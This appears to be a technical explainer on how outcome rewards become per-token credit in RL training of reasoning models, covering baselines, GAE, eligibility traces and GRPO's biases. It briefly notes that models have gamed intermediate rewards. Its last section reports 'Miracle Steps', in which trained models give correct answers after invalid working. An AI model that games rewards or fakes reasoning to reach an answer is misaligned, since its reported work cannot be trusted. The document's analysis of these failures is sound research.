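# Spreading outcome rewards over a language model's reasoning steps: bias, variance and what gets reinforced

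## How one reward at the end becomes credit for each step

Reinforcement learning trains a system on scores for its own behaviour rather than on examples to copy. For language models, it often uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and the program scores each one, usually 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and 0 otherwise. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters to make solutions like the correct ones more likely. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as the first models to succeed with this training, and the rest of the industry soon adopted it.

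A solution can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model gets only one score, at the end. A failed solution may contain a good idea followed by an algebra mistake, and both get the same score of 0. Working out which actions in a long sequence deserve credit or blame for the result is called the credit assignment problem, and it is much older than language models. Many methods now try to solve it for reasoning by treating the steps of a solution differently. Some recompute each step's share of the final score. Others give extra rewards along the way, and models have sometimes learned to collect these rewards without solving more problems. The two approaches can fail in different ways because of the arithmetic that turns one final score into a change in every token's probability.

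### Writing as a series of decisions

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes text generation using the states, actions and rewards of reinforcement learning theory. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token. The policy, or rule for picking actions, is the language model itself, which gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and samples one. The reward is zero at every token until the text ends, when the checking program assigns the outcome reward $R$.

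Appending a token to a text has only one possible result, whereas a robot that sends the same command to the same motor twice may end up in two different places. All the randomness therefore comes from the model's sampling, which makes several of the formulas simpler than they are in robotics.

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_t$ the $t$-th token, $T$ the position of the last token, and $h_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$ the prefix, which is all the text available to the model when it chooses $y_t$. A model with parameters $\theta$ chooses that token with probability $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$. A reasoning step is typically a line or a paragraph and so contains many tokens, but the same mathematics applies if we treat the whole step as a single action whose log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens.

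### The policy gradient

Training aims to raise the expected outcome reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, where the expectation runs over the solutions the model might write. To raise it one needs its gradient, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ climbs fastest. Written out directly, the gradient is a sum over every possible text, which nobody can compute. The identity $\nabla \pi = \pi \, \nabla \log \pi$ turns it into an average over texts that the model actually samples:

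$$\nabla_\theta J = \sum_y R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)\Big].$$

The last equality holds because the probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, go through the same derivation for the general case, where the environment has its own dynamics. The terms for those dynamics drop out of the gradient because they don't depend on $\theta$. Ronald Williams published the resulting algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992.

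REINFORCE samples a solution, finds the parameter change that would make each of its tokens more likely, and moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the reward $R$. The number multiplying $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ is the token's *credit*. Positive credit makes the token more likely in that context, and negative credit makes it less likely. In REINFORCE, every token's credit is $R$. Nearly all work on credit assignment for language models replaces $R$ with a separate number $\hat A_t$ for each token.

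The estimate is right on average but very noisy. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) explain that the effect of each action is confounded with the effects of the actions before and after it, so the variance grows as the sequence gets longer. The standard first remedy is to credit each action only with the rewards that come after it, since an action can't affect earlier rewards. This doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end, because every token precedes it and still gets $R$.

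### Baselines

The next remedy does help. Subtract from $R$ some number $b(h_t)$ that depends on the prefix but not on the token whose credit is at stake, and use $R - b(h_t)$ as the credit. Any such baseline leaves the average gradient exactly where it was, and the proof takes one line. Fix a prefix $h$ and average the baseline's contribution over the tokens the model might choose there:

$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid h)\, b(h)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = b(h) \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid h) = b(h)\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

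The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to 1 whatever the parameters are, so pushing them all by the same amount has no effect on average. This holds whether the baseline $b$ is the average success rate on the problem or an arbitrary number such as 17.

A well-chosen baseline, however, greatly reduces the noise. Suppose the model chooses between tokens A and B, each with probability one half, and goes on to solve the problem 90% of the time after A and 70% after B. A single logit controls the choice, so the derivative of the log-probability is +0.5 when the model picks A and −0.5 when it picks B. With plain $R$ as credit, the gradient estimate from one sample has mean 0.05 and variance 0.1975. Subtracting the overall success rate of 0.8 from $R$ leaves the mean at 0.05 but reduces the variance to 0.0375, less than a fifth of its previous value. Without the baseline, training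 makes B more likely every time B succeeds, and favors A overall only because A succeeds slightly more often. With the baseline, the credit is only +0.2 for a success and −0.8 for a failure.

The proof doesn't strictly require the baseline to depend only on the prefix. Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026), in *Le Critique*, state a looser sufficient condition: the baseline may also use outside information that is statistically independent of the current token given the prefix. This allows a reference solution, or the scores of other solutions that the model sampled separately for the same problem. It excludes the solution's own later tokens and final score, because both can depend on the current token. In practice, people can break this condition by fitting a predictor closely to the outcomes of a batch and then using it as the baseline for the same batch, which leaks the outcomes into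 the baseline. Schulman and colleagues note that in the extreme case, the predictor fits the outcomes so well that no prediction error remains and the estimated gradient is zero. They therefore update the policy before the predictor.

### Value, advantage and the surprise δ

The natural baseline is the *value* of the prefix,

$$V(h) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid h],$$

which for a 0-or-1 reward is just the probability that the current model, continuing from $h$, ends up with the right answer. Set beside it the expected reward when the model chooses a particular token $y$ at $h$ and then carries on as usual. The difference between the two is the *advantage* of $y$: how much that token raises or lowers the expected outcome compared with the model's average choice at that point. Credit equal to the advantage has almost the lowest variance that a policy gradient can have, according to Schulman and colleagues.

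In text generation, choosing $y_t$ at $h_t$ always leads to the prefix $h_{t+1}$, so the advantage is $V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t)$, as Lambert notes. The ideal credit for a reasoning step is therefore the change it makes in the chance of success.

Nobody knows $V$, of course. One can train a second model, the *critic*, to predict it, and use its predictions $\hat V$ instead. This gives the *temporal-difference error*. In its general form, with a reward $r_t$ at every token and a discount factor $\gamma$ that shrinks later rewards, it is

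$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t).$$

Work on language models almost always sets $\gamma = 1$. With one reward at the end, $\delta_t$ is then the change in the critic's prediction, $\hat V(h_{t+1}) - \hat V(h_t)$, for every token but the last. For the last token, it is $R - \hat V(h_T)$. *Bootstrapping* means using the predicted value of a later state in place of the outcome that followed.

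The idea comes from Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, a paper about prediction in general. Sutton's example is a weatherman who forecasts Saturday's weather every day of the week. If the forecast is a 50% chance of rain on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises the forecast for days like Monday straight away, on the strength of Tuesday's. The conventional method waits for Saturday and compares every forecast with what happened. The two meet in a simple identity. The gap between an early prediction and the final outcome is the sum of all the changes in prediction in between:

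$$R - \hat V(h_t) = \delta_t + \delta_{t+1} + \dots + \delta_T.$$

When the changes in prediction are added up, the intermediate predictions cancel in pairs. So one can credit a token with only the next change, all the changes up to the end, or something in between.

Learning from an estimate of a later position can be more accurate than learning from the true outcome, as an example from Sutton shows. Suppose long experience with a board game has established that a certain position loses 90% of the time. A player then reaches a new position, moves from it into the bad one, and happens to win. A method that learns only from outcomes rates the new position as excellent, because the only game played from it was a win. A temporal-difference method rates it based on the position it led to, and so correctly rates it as bad, since the win was luck. However, this argument depends on long experience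 with the bad position. A language model almost never writes the same partial solution twice, so its critic has to estimate the value of positions it has never seen from their resemblance to others.

### From λ-returns to GAE

The "something in the middle" has a standard form. Looking $k$ tokens ahead of $h_t$ gives the estimate $\hat V(h_{t+k})$, or $R$ itself if the text has ended by then. The *λ-return* averages these estimates with weights that shrink by a factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, for each further token of lookahead:

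$$G_t^\lambda = (1-\lambda) \sum_{k=1}^{T-t} \lambda^{k-1}\, \hat V(h_{t+k}) + \lambda^{T-t} R.$$

At $\lambda = 0$ only the critic's very next prediction counts (except at the last token, where the next thing is $R$). At $\lambda = 1$ the predictions drop out and only $R$ is left. Subtract the critic's value for the current prefix, and the result is the credit that Schulman and colleagues named *generalized advantage estimation*, or GAE:

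$$\hat A_t^\lambda = G_t^\lambda - \hat V(h_t) = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} \lambda^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The two expressions agree because the $k$-token estimate minus $\hat V(h_t)$ equals $\delta_t + \dots + \delta_{t+k-1}$. The surprise $\delta_{t+l}$ therefore appears in every estimate that covers more than $l$ tokens, and the weights of those estimates add up to $\lambda^l$. Each token gets its own surprise in full and later surprises at a geometric discount. PPO, the common training algorithm that uses a critic, computes credit with this formula. Programs evaluate it from the end of the text to the start, using $\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \hat A_{t+1}$.

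### Three steps, worked through

Suppose the model solves a certain problem half the time, so the true value of the bare prompt is 0.5. In one attempt it begins with a good idea, which lifts the chance of success to 0.8. Its second step is a mistake, though one it could still recover from, and the chance drops to 0.4. The third step doesn't recover, and the final answer is wrong: $R = 0$. The surprises are

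$$\delta_1 = 0.8 - 0.5 = +0.3, \qquad \delta_2 = 0.4 - 0.8 = -0.4, \qquad \delta_3 = 0 - 0.4 = -0.4.$$

The table shows each step's credit under several settings, first using a critic with exact values and then using one that wrongly estimates the value after the good first step as 0.3.

| Credit | Step 1 (good) | Step 2 (bad) | Step 3 (bad) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values, λ = 0 | +0.3 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
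| True values, λ = 0.5 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| True values, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Equal credit, R − 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Critic says 0.3, λ = 0 | −0.2 | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Critic says 0.3, λ = 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| Critic says 0.3, λ = 1 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

With true values and $\lambda = 0$, every step gets exactly its advantage. Raising $\lambda$ makes the credit for step 1 worse, because more and more of the later failure flows back to it, and at $\lambda = 1$ the good step takes a full −0.5. Equal credit does the same to step 1 and can't tell the three steps apart at all. (GRPO, the common algorithm without a critic, assigns credit in this way, with the average score of several solutions to the same problem in the role of the 0.5.)

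$\lambda = 1$ looks bad in this one attempt, but it gives step 1 the right credit on average. After the good first step, the model succeeds 80% of the time, and step 1 gets $1 - 0.5 = +0.5$. In the other 20% it gets −0.5. The average is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = +0.3$, exactly the step's advantage. The same holds for any $\lambda$ as long as the critic is perfect, since later surprises then average out to zero. But a high $\lambda$ makes the credit vary more between attempts. Here the credit for step 1 has a standard deviation of 0.4 around a mean of 0.3, so it takes a fair number of attempts before the average reliably has the right sign.

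### When the critic is wrong

In the bottom half of the table, the critic underrates the position after step 1. At $\lambda = 0$, this flips the sign of the credit for the first two steps. The good step gets −0.2 and the mistake gets +0.1, so training makes the good step less likely and the mistake more likely.

These two errors differ in kind. The error in step 2's credit is a shifted baseline. Whatever the model writes as its second step, the critic's mistaken 0.3 replaces the true 0.8, so the step receives 0.5 too much. An average second step therefore gets +0.5, and this one, at +0.1, is still well below average. By the baseline proof, the average gradient at that point is unharmed. The proof doesn't cover the error in step 1's credit, because only this first step leads to the position that the critic underrates, so only this step is penalized. Since appending text involves no chance,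 at $\lambda = 0$ step 1 gets −0.2 in every attempt that starts this way.

This works in general. Let $\varepsilon_t = \hat V(h_t) - V(h_t)$ be the critic's error at each prefix, with no error once the text has ended. Putting $V + \varepsilon$ into the GAE formula changes the credit of token $t$ by

$$-\varepsilon_t + (1-\lambda)\big(\varepsilon_{t+1} + \lambda\, \varepsilon_{t+2} + \lambda^2 \varepsilon_{t+3} + \dots\big).$$

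The term $-\varepsilon_t$ depends only on the prefix, so it adds no bias. The terms in the bracket depend on where token $t$ led, so they can bias the gradient, except at $\lambda = 1$, where their factor is zero. In the example, $\varepsilon = -0.5$ after step 1, so the average credit of step 1 is $0.3 - 0.5(1-\lambda)$, which is negative for any $\lambda$ below 0.4. At $\lambda = 0.5$ it is 0.05, so the good step is still reinforced on average, but only slightly.

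Schulman and colleagues state the general result that the estimator with $\lambda = 1$ is unbiased however bad the critic is, and that $\lambda < 1$ introduces bias only when the critic is inaccurate. Venkatraman and colleagues repeat it for language models. An inaccurate baseline still adds noise at $\lambda = 1$, though. In the table, the misjudgment moves step 2's credit at $\lambda = 1$ from −0.8 to −0.3.

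When $\lambda = 1$, a critic supplies only a baseline. Venkatraman and colleagues tested how much the quality of that baseline matters by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on puzzles, program-reasoning questions and Sudoku. They compared three baselines: the average score of a group of solutions (where they sampled groups), an ordinary critic, and a critic that could also see information hidden from the model, such as the solved Sudoku grid. The better-informed critic gave the highest training reward in all four of their settings, with the biggest gain on Sudoku. On the program questions, the ordinary critic did slightly worse than the group average. They ran only two or three random seeds per setting, so the small gaps may be unreliable. Still, the pattern fits the theory that better predictions reduce noise and that a mediocre critic may not beat a simple average.

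People disagree about where to set $\lambda$. Schulman and colleagues found that intermediate values worked best on most of their simulated control tasks, between 0.92 and 0.98 for balancing a pole and between 0.96 and 0.99 for a walking biped, and that $\lambda = 0$ gave too much bias to be usable. For a biped learning to stand up, 0.96 and 1 did about equally well. However, their simulated robots received a reward every hundredth of a second, whereas a language model may get one score after thousands of tokens. Lambert gives 0.95 as a common default for fine-tuning language models, but Venkatraman and colleagues say that lower values should generally be avoided there because of the bias. Practice seems to match their advice, though partly by default. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all methods for language models use full outcomes and that bootstrapping is rare.

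### The same credit from a running memory

The GAE formula looks forward. To find the credit of token $t$, one waits for the surprises that come after it and adds them up with decaying weights, which is why the textbooks call this the *forward view*. One can also stand at each surprise and look back, asking which earlier tokens should share in it. This *backward view* needs a running record called an *eligibility trace*. Write $g_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid h_t)$ for the direction that makes token $t$ more likely. The trace starts at zero, and at every token it decays by $\lambda$ and takes in the newest direction:

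$$e_t = \lambda\, e_{t-1} + g_t.$$

Each time a surprise $\delta_t$ arrives, the algorithm adds $\delta_t e_t$ to the update. The total comes out the same as in the forward view, because the two differ only in the order of a double sum:

$$\sum_{t} \Big(\sum_{k \ge t} \lambda^{k-t}\, \delta_k\Big)\, g_t \;=\; \sum_{k} \delta_k \Big(\sum_{t \le k} \lambda^{k-t} g_t\Big) \;=\; \sum_k \delta_k\, e_k.$$

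The bracket on the left is GAE, and the bracket on the right is the trace. In the three-step example at $\lambda = 0.5$, with true values, the traces are $g_1$, then $g_2 + 0.5\, g_1$, then $g_3 + 0.5\, g_2 + 0.25\, g_1$. Multiplying them by the surprises +0.3, −0.4 and −0.4 and collecting terms gives $g_1$ a weight of $0.3 - 0.2 - 0.1 = 0$, $g_2$ a weight of $-0.4 - 0.2 = -0.6$ and $g_3$ a weight of −0.4, as in the table. (The equality is exact only if the parameters stay fixed while the text unfolds. If the algorithm updates them after every token, the two views drift apart slightly. And the end-to-start recursion that programs use for GAE is, despite its direction, the forward view: it needs the whole solution before it can begin.)

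The lecture slides *Eligibility Traces* describe the trace as "a short-term, fading memory". Sutton introduced the decaying trace for training predictors, where it holds gradients of past predictions. Its original appeal was that a learner could update as it went without storing the whole sequence. Sutton proved that at $\lambda = 1$, with linear predictions, the procedure makes exactly the same changes over a sequence as the classical rule that waits for the outcome. Sutton's only justification for exponential decay in that paper is convenience. Other weightings are possible, but this one needs only the previous trace and the newest gradient.

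Kimura and Kobayashi (1998), in *An Analysis of Actor/Critic Algorithms Using Eligibility Traces*, analysed a method that keeps such a trace for the policy itself; most earlier theory had dealt only with traces in the critic. The abstract of the 2000 journal version describes the method as an extension of REINFORCE in which the critic provides the baseline. Because the policy follows the gradient of the actual return, it can learn fairly well even when the critic is "hopelessly inaccurate" by the standards of earlier methods, and it learns much faster with an accurate critic. In the notation above, this is the $\lambda = 1$ result, where a critic's errors can only add noise. Schulman and colleagues credit the GAE formula to this work and a 2009 paper by Paweł Wawrzyński. Their stated contribution is an analysis that extends the formula to training in large batches.

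### Three things people call bias

The word "bias" turns up all over the literature on step-level credit, and it covers at least three situations that call for different repairs.

*Estimator bias* is a systematic error in the credit while the goal stays the same. The underrated first step at $\lambda = 0$ is an example. Training still aims at correct answers, but it gives the wrong credit to the steps that lead to them, and more samples don't correct the error. For that reason, Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise. A biased method can fail to converge, or settle on a solution that isn't even locally optimal. A more accurate critic or a higher $\lambda$ reduces the bias.

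A *changed objective* is a reward whose best policy differs from the best policy under $R$. Suppose that, on top of $R$, a trainer paid the model the value of every intermediate position it reached. The failed three-step solution would collect $0.8 + 0.4 + 0 = 1.2$. A solution that wrote down the correct answer in a single step would pass through no intermediate positions and collect 1. Every number in the calculation is accurate, there is no noise in it, and the wrong solution wins. Better estimates can't help, because the training is doing precisely what the reward asks. (If the trainer pays the *changes* in value instead, the failed solution earns −0.5 and the correct one +0.5, and the right order is back; potential-based shaping generalizes this trick.)

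Another case is *noisy credit for the right objective*. At $\lambda = 1$, or under equal credit, the good first step receives −0.5 in one attempt out of five. Someone who inspects that attempt may well call the method biased, because training punished sound reasoning. Over many attempts the average credit is right, and more samples or a better baseline would reduce the noise. But real training runs are finite, and a badly timed series of unlucky samples can weaken a good habit before the errors average out.

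The discount factor $\gamma$ can be treated as part of the estimator or as part of the objective. Setting $\gamma < 1$ shrinks the final reward more for tokens further from the end. Schulman and colleagues treat this as a way to reduce variance, in which case it biases the estimate of an undiscounted objective, however accurate the critic is. If the discounted sum is itself the objective, a short correct solution scores higher than a long one, so $\gamma < 1$ acts as a preference for brevity, as Yang and colleagues point out. With $\gamma = 1$ nothing is discounted, so the two interpretations are equivalent.

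The effect of a piece of information also depends on where it enters training. At $\lambda = 1$, giving the critic a reference solution can change only the baseline, so the best policy stays the same. In self-distillation, the reference solution goes to a copy of the model that serves as a teacher, and the model trains to match the teacher's token probabilities. Venkatraman and colleagues observe that this does change the best policy, and that the teacher may favour reasoning that the model could never reproduce without seeing the answer. Similarly, a trained model's estimate of the chance of success is a baseline if it is subtracted from $R$ and a reward if it is added. Shen and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward signal from changes to the advantage computed from it. Learned critics, eligibility traces and values estimated by sampling continuations from a half-finished solution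 all change the advantage. Rewarding the model for the scores of its steps changes the reward signal, and the form of that added reward determines whether correct answers are still the best way to maximise the total.

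## Equal credit for every token: GRPO

PPO's critic is usually a second model about as large as the language model. It takes up memory and computing time, and it is hard to train when the only score arrives at the end. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to remove the critic. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a later reasoning model trained with GRPO, adds that in long reasoning the model often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, so the final score is even harder for a critic to predict from a partial solution.

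GRPO replaces the critic with a baseline computed by averaging the scores of a group of solutions to the same problem. DeepSeek used groups of 64 in the 2024 work and groups of 16 for R1-Zero, the version of R1 it trained by reinforcement learning alone.

### One number per solution

Let the $K$ solutions in a group have scores $R_1, \dots, R_K$, with mean $\bar R$ and standard deviation $s$. The credit of token $t$ in solution $i$ is

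$$\hat A_{i,t} = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{s} \qquad \text{for every } t.$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $t$, so every token in a solution gets the same credit, whether it is part of the opening remarks, the decisive substitution or a slip in the last line. If two solutions out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so every token in the two correct solutions gets +1.73 and every token in the six wrong ones gets −0.58. If all eight solutions are correct, or all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

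Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, state this uniformity as a theorem and attribute it to the output-only reward, but that reward isn't enough on its own. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ trains on the same single score, yet its credit, $R - \hat V(h_t)$, varies from token to token because the critic's estimate depends on the prefix. Credit is uniform when the reward is a single final score and the baseline depends only on the prompt.

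### Small departures from the true gradient

Leave out the division by $s$ for a moment. What remains is REINFORCE with the group average as its baseline, which is very nearly unbiased for expected accuracy. The one flaw is that the average includes the solution's own score, which a baseline must not use. Venkatraman and colleagues show that this hardly matters:

$$R_i - \bar R = \frac{K-1}{K}\Big(R_i - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j\Big).$$

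The bracket on the right uses only the other solutions' scores, so it is unbiased. The method that uses it directly is called RLOO, for "leave one out". Including the solution's own score shrinks every credit by the same factor, 15/16 in a group of 16, which has the same effect as a slightly lower learning rate.

Mishra and colleagues also argue that GRPO becomes biased in tasks with several stages and a reward at each, because it subtracts the value of the starting point instead of the value of the current state. But the error they derive is the sum of the rewards already collected and the difference between those two values. Both terms depend only on what came before the action, so by the baseline proof they add noise but no bias.

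Dividing by $s$ changes how much each problem counts. With 0-or-1 scores and a large group, $s$ is close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on the problem. That is 0.5 for a problem the model solves half the time and 0.22 for one it solves 5% of the time, so the harder problem's gradient gets 2.3 times as much weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls this a difficulty bias, since very easy and very hard problems gain weight relative to the rest. The division gives every group with mixed results the same root-mean-square credit, 1. Without it, the 50/50 groups would have the largest. *What Broke & Why* (2026) therefore isn't quite right to describe the division as giving very easy and very hard problems larger credits than the 50/50 ones.

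Since $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ is the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, training with large groups optimizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over the problems instead of the average success rate. Both rise with $p$, so a model able to solve everything would be best by either measure. The best model can differ between the two measures when getting better at one problem makes the model worse at another. In practice groups are small, which weakens the extra weight on problems with success rates near 0 or 1. At a 5% success rate, all 16 solutions in a group are wrong 44% of the time, and the problem then has no effect on training.

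Solution length matters more, because the original GRPO objective averages over the tokens of each solution before averaging over solutions. A token's effective credit is therefore $\hat A_i / T_i$, where $T_i$ is the solution's length. Tokens in a correct solution get more credit if the solution is short, and tokens in a wrong solution get a smaller penalty if it is long. For example, with a credit of −1, the penalty per token is 0.001 in a 1,000-token wrong solution and 0.00025 in a 4,000-token one.

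This changes the objective, in the previous section's terms. REINFORCE increases the expected value of whatever score it multiplies by. Ignoring $s$, the score here is $(R - b)/T$, where $b$ is the current success rate. Suppose $b$ is 0.5, and the model's approaches include a hasty one that takes 100 tokens and works 60% of the time and a careful one that takes 1,000 tokens and works 90% of the time. Their average scores are $0.1/100 = 0.001$ and $0.4/1000 = 0.0004$, so training strengthens both but strengthens the hasty approach more, even though it is less accurate.

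*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with and without the two divisions. With ordinary GRPO, solutions kept getting longer even as the reward gains slowed. The repaired version, Dr. GRPO ("done right"), limited this growth and produced much shorter wrong answers on the test problems, with no loss of accuracy. Some of the growth in length that researchers had often taken as a sign of a model learning to reflect may come from a division in the loss function.

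The same work found the division by length in five open-source implementations of PPO, whose stated objective doesn't contain it. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports that a simpler fine-tuning method also produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than on correct ones alone, which fits the idea that wrong answers drive the growth. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), most training libraries now divide by the total number of tokens in the group, so all tokens in a problem's solutions carry equal weight apart from the advantage. Dr. GRPO's fixed constant is slightly cleaner, because the total still depends on the solutions' lengths.

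### One step in a hundred

These biases have cheap repairs. The noise that comes from equal credit is harder to remove.

Imagine a solution with 100 steps, of which only one matters. The model makes that step well half the time. It then solves the problem with probability 0.9, and otherwise with probability 0.1, so its overall success rate is 0.5. With a large group and no division by $s$, every step gets +0.5 in a success and −0.5 in a failure. A good choice at the decisive step earns, on average,

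$$0.9 \times 0.5 - 0.1 \times 0.5 = +0.4,$$

and a bad choice earns −0.4. These are exactly the step's advantages, so equal credit gets the average right. Each of the other 99 steps has an average credit of 0, which is also right, but in any one sample it gets +0.5 or −0.5, a standard deviation of 0.5.

Averaging over $n$ samples reduces that noise to $0.5/\sqrt{n}$. Getting it down to 0.04, a tenth of the signal, requires about $(0.5/0.04)^2 \approx 156$ samples. If each step's credit were its true advantage, the irrelevant steps would get 0 every time, and a single sample would show which step mattered.

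That is the noise from one irrelevant step, and there are 99. If all the steps push the parameters the same distance in mutually perpendicular directions, the combined noise in one sample is $0.5\sqrt{99} \approx 5$, compared with a signal of 0.4. Averaging about 155 samples reduces the noise to the size of the signal, and reducing it to a tenth of the signal takes about 15,500. The number of samples needed grows in proportion to the number of irrelevant steps.

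DeepSeek's figures for R1-Zero suggest why training works anyway. The model trained on each problem about 1.6 times on average, with 16 solutions each time. That is about 26 solutions per problem, far too few to single out a reasoning step that occurs in only one problem. But the run had 10,400 training steps with 512 solutions each, or more than five million solutions. A habit such as checking an answer by substitution turns up in thousands of different problems, and its credit averages over all of them. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Equal credit may therefore be good enough for teaching general habits but poor at teaching the particular moves a hard problem needs, though DeepSeek didn't test that distinction.

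Equal credit works less well on longer tasks. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment, calls it a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. Simple school problems take about 500 tokens, whereas software agents in one setup that Zhang cites averaged 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If a bad command on turn 3 makes such a run fail, dozens of sensible actions after it get the same penalty.

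Some direct evidence suggests that most tokens contribute little but noise. Shen and colleagues review experiments that trained only on the minority of tokens where the model was least certain what to write next. Performance stayed the same or improved, while training only on the most predictable tokens reduced performance.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *R3L*, try to reduce the noise by having the model diagnose a flawed attempt and restart from the turn where it went wrong. Training then updates only the parts that differ after the shared beginning. They also point out that the model's output becomes more random when most of a group fails. Training makes the wrong tokens less likely, and with few correct solutions to reinforce, the freed probability spreads over the whole vocabulary. Their full method, which also gives extra weight to successes, improved on its baselines by a relative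 5% to 52%, but it changes the training data as well as the credit, so those figures don't isolate the value of finer credit.

Finer credit can also make training worse. *Skip-Connected Policy Optimization for Implicit Advantage* (2026) warns that over a long run the instability it introduces may outweigh the benefit, and that coarse but stable credit may work better. Estimating finer credit also often takes extra computation, so a fair comparison gives GRPO the same computing budget.

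### The rank-2 result

Mishra and colleagues looked for the effects of equal credit in the gradients. Because all tokens of a solution share one credit, the solution's contribution to the update is that credit times a single vector, the direction in parameter space that makes the entire text more likely. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model with GRPO on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, using groups of 2, 4 and 8 solutions and three random seeds. Every 50 updates, they stacked the solutions' contributions for selected layers into a matrix, one row per solution, and computed its singular values $\sigma_i$. The *effective rank*, $(\sum \sigma_i)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^2$, measures how many directions the rows effectively span.

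It stayed near 2 for all three group sizes. They conclude that each GRPO update moves the parameters along only about two directions, however many solutions the model writes, and that equal credit is a bottleneck for multi-step reasoning.

The measurement supports a weaker conclusion than that. A group of two can't have a rank above 2, so only the larger groups are informative. The update is the sum of the rows, so it is a single direction whatever the rank. The effective rank describes how varied the solutions' contributions are, and unequal credits lower it by themselves. If one solution in a group of eight has a different result from the rest, its credit is seven times as large as each of the others. Eight contributions that were perpendicular and equally long before being weighted by credit would then have an effective rank of 3.5. Such lopsided groups are probably common on an easy dataset.

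The experiment also had no comparison run with token-level credit, so it can't show that equal credit caused the low rank. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of whether token-level baselines would raise the rank to future work. Larger groups did learn faster in their runs, because they estimate the update's direction better.

### Shortcuts that reach the right answer

Because each step's average credit equals its advantage, training strengthens steps that raise the chance of a correct final answer. These steps are usually sound, since valid algebra leads to right answers more often than invalid algebra does, but training also strengthens unsound steps that raise that chance.

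Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, measured how often that happens. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 9,000 problems with the usual outcome reward. They used PPO instead of GRPO, but the reward was the same, so the goal was too. Human annotators then read the model's solutions to competition problems and judged 152 of the 403 with correct answers (38%) to be unsound.

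The flaws fell into six types. Some were lapses of rigor, such as dividing by $x$ without checking that it isn't zero, or inferring a general rule from a few cases. Others led to the right answer by coincidence, like cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4. In others, called *Miracle Steps*, the correct result appears after working that is wrong or makes no sense. In one illustration, the model derives $x = -827$ from a wrong equation, then writes the correct value, $x = 73$, on the next line.

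To find out where Miracle Steps come from, they made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 likeliest answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had produced a Miracle Step, compared with 63% of the problems with other kinds of flaw. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 random guesses would include the right one only about 6% of the time. They suspect that the model memorized many of the answers from its original training data, but they describe the link to Miracle Steps as a correlation.

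Discouraging this behavior requires a different reward, because better credit assignment would not remove it. Suppose the chance of success has fallen to 0.1 by the time the model has written −827. Writing 73 raises it to nearly 1, so the true advantage of the jump is about +0.9. Under perfect step-level credit, the unjustified jump would therefore receive more credit than any other step in the solution.

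Mang and colleagues built one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, with points for things like checking conditions and linking each step to the next. A second 4-billion-parameter model learned to apply the rubrics and give each solution a mark from 0 to 10, which replaced the 0-or-1 reward. Each solution still gets a single number, so the rubric changes the objective but doesn't assign credit to particular parts of the text.

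Replacing the outcome reward with the rubric raised the share of 2024 AIME problems solved from 26.7% to 62.6%. A problem counted as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a correct answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. Miracle Steps fell by 71%, from 175 to 50.

The human labels show a much smaller change. Annotators judged the reasoning unsound in 153 of the rubric-trained model's 457 correct solutions (33%), compared with 38% before. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. The 71% figure comes from Gemini's labels and leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, so it excludes flaws that the rubric can't catch. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

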